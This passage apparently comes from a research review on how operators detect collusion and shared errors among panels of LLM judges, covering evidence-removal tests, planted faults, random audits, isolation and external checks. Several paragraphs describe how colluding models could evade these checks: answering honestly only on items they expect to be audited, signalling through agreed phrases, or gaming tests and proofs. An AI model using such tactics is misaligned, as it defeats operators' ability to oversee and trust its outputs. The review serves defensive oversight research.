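In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, systems including single judges and a panel with several roles received 300 claims with the relevant evidence removed and only unrelated passages left. They should have declined to decide, but they gave verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of these verdicts may have come from the models' memory and been correct, so a verdict without evidence isn't always an error.

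Changing the evidence is a more demanding test. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. The researchers made some small edits that changed the right verdict, such as replacing "in this basin" with "in all basins", and others that should not matter, such as changes in tone or clause order. Human annotators confirmed the effect of the verdict-changing edits. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that called for a new one.

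Chen and colleagues explain that both figures are necessary because a model could pass one of the tests without reading the claims properly. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 100% on the harmless edits and 0% on the others. One that changes its verdict after any edit gets the reverse scores.

The results also suggest that an unchanged verdict is a weak sign of collusion. If honest judges fail to respond to 68% of such edits and colluding ones never respond, an unchanged verdict multiplies the odds of collusion by only about 1.5. A verdict given after the evidence has been removed is a stronger sign. If honest models still give a verdict 7% to 14% of the time and colluding ones always do, it multiplies the odds by 7 to 14.

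Asking a judge to list its evidence does not remove the need to change the judge. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence on both sides of a claim before giving a verdict. When the evidence conflicted, judges that chose one side had usually listed evidence against that side, though two open-weight models did so less often (in 47% and 35% of cases).

A strategic model could defeat these tests by recognising an edited item and answering it honestly. If the operator compares only pairs of opposite claims, a coalition could also keep its false answers consistent, so that they would not count towards the consistency floor.

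### Planted items and random audits

Planting faults shows whether a panel can find errors of a known kind. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model looked for a flaw planted in each of 24 medical prediction models, using only queries. It audited each model three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on the same model always agreed, so the repeats added no information. The result is equivalent to 23 successes in 24 attempts, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99%.

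A high detection rate means little if the judge also flags correct work. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) therefore pairs each answer that has a planted fault with a matching correct answer. It counts a detection only if the judge identifies the planted fault, then subtracts the rate at which the judge flags correct answers. A judge that identifies 80% of faults and flags 70% of correct answers would score 10 points.

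The planted items must also resemble the real ones. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on the sequence of actions it reads, so rates measured on one agent's work may be wrong for another's. It proposes auditing a random sample of real items with known probabilities, but does not test the full procedure on real agents with live judges. Each audited item that had a 10% chance of selection counts as ten items when the operator estimates the overall error rate.

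The operator can estimate the rate of false agreement by auditing a random sample of the claims that the whole panel accepted. If a reliable check shows that 12 of 300 sampled claims are false, the estimated rate is 4%, with a margin of about 2 points either way. If none are false, the rate is probably below 1%. This method works whatever caused the agreement, but the operator has to establish the truth of every claim in the sample.

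As with spot checks, a strategic model may answer honestly only on the items it expects the operator to check. Choosing the audit sample after the models have answered makes those items harder to predict, but the model could still give false answers so rarely that a small sample would probably miss them.

### Isolation and surface cues

The experiments described earlier tested isolation by comparing models that read each other's answers with models that worked alone, and by comparing groups that had a private channel with groups that didn't. Ding's data show how much agreement can remain when nobody exchanges answers. Fifty-three people ran the tests using their own prompts. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave a confident wrong answer to every person who asked. However, an average of only 2.5 people asked each question, and some of the official answers may have been wrong.

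Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with each of three Claude models on questions that both models got wrong. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10 of 15 questions and as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14, about twice as often as expected by chance. It matched Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12, which was not statistically significant. The models could not copy each other, so the matches point to a shared flaw, a shared cue or a faulty answer key.

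To test one possible cue, the position of the answer options, Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, although these changes are uncertain with so few questions. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer was the same across the original order and two shuffles on only 35% of questions. Both models chose option D less often than expected, regardless of its content. Some of their apparent confidence therefore came from the position of the options.

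*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer made 14 judges from different developers about 13 percentage points less likely, on average, to reject it. Explanations designed to persuade had no greater effect than ordinary ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

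An operator who changes a cue learns only about that cue. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) could estimate which wrong answers a model preferred on each question, but not whether the preference came from biases in its training. Colluding models could also switch to a cue the operator hasn't changed. Isolation would fail if they had agreed on a rule in advance.

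### Hiding who said what

*When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) tested debates in which agents could not see who had written each response. Hiding the names reduced harmful changes of answer more than it reduced helpful corrections. When names were visible, identity bias grew over more rounds and could also grow with more participants. If agreement falls after the operator hides the names, at least some of that agreement depended on who was speaking.

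A model told to ignore a source may still be influenced by it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* cites earlier work in which judges moved toward a score they had seen, even after being told to disregard it. In one of the paper's systems, two models propose quotations as evidence for or against a claim, and a third, the auditor, decides what each quotation shows. To prevent such influence, the system hides from the auditor both who proposed the quotation and which side it was meant to support. It accepts the evidence only if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's.

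Hiding this information did not remove shared errors. When the system reached a verdict, it was right 77% to 81% of the time, and a larger auditor or one from another family did not make it more accurate. Because every version hid the proposers' views, the study doesn't show how much hiding them helped.

Models in a coalition might recognise each other by their writing style or by an agreed phrase. An operator could have a program rewrite every message in a uniform style, but this might remove useful details, and models could still signal through the content of their arguments.

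### Checks outside the panel

The most direct way to expose a shared error is to use a check that doesn't depend on the models' judgement, such as running code or verifying a formal proof. In the earlier made-up panel with misleading items, five matching votes multiplied the odds that the answer was right by about 7. Suppose a test passes every correct patch and 10% of broken ones, whether or not the item is misleading. A pass then multiplies the odds by another 10, for a combined factor of about 70.

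A different type of model isn't necessarily an independent check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a specialised decision model with three language models grading the same work. When the decision model was confidently wrong, the language models' median grade matched its wrong answer in 73 of 84 cases.

Checks by a program also cover only part of most questions. A test covers only the cases its author thought of, and if a model wrote both the code and the test, the same misunderstanding can affect both. A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem answers the operator's question. In the fact-checking system above, a program confirms that each quotation appears in the source, but a model still has to interpret it.

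An imperfect outside check can also make judges appear to share errors that they don't. If the check rates an answer one point too low, every judge will appear to rate it one point too high. Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measures whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact test and a separate judge. For each answer, the operator calculates the judges' errors relative to each measure and multiplies the two results, then averages the products over many answers. The measures' errors cancel out, leaving the judges' shared error.

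The method worked in simulations but was not informative on real mathematics problems. Afrin and Shihab had 80 pairs of answers and estimated that they would need about 100,000. Open-ended questions are even harder because they usually have no exact test. When Afrin and Shihab used two models from different families as the outside measures, the two models' scores correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

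A strategic model could also try to satisfy the check without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that works only on the tested cases or by proving an easier statement than the one intended. The operator can make this harder by hiding some tests, running them where the models can't alter the results, and having someone outside the panel write the statement to be proved.
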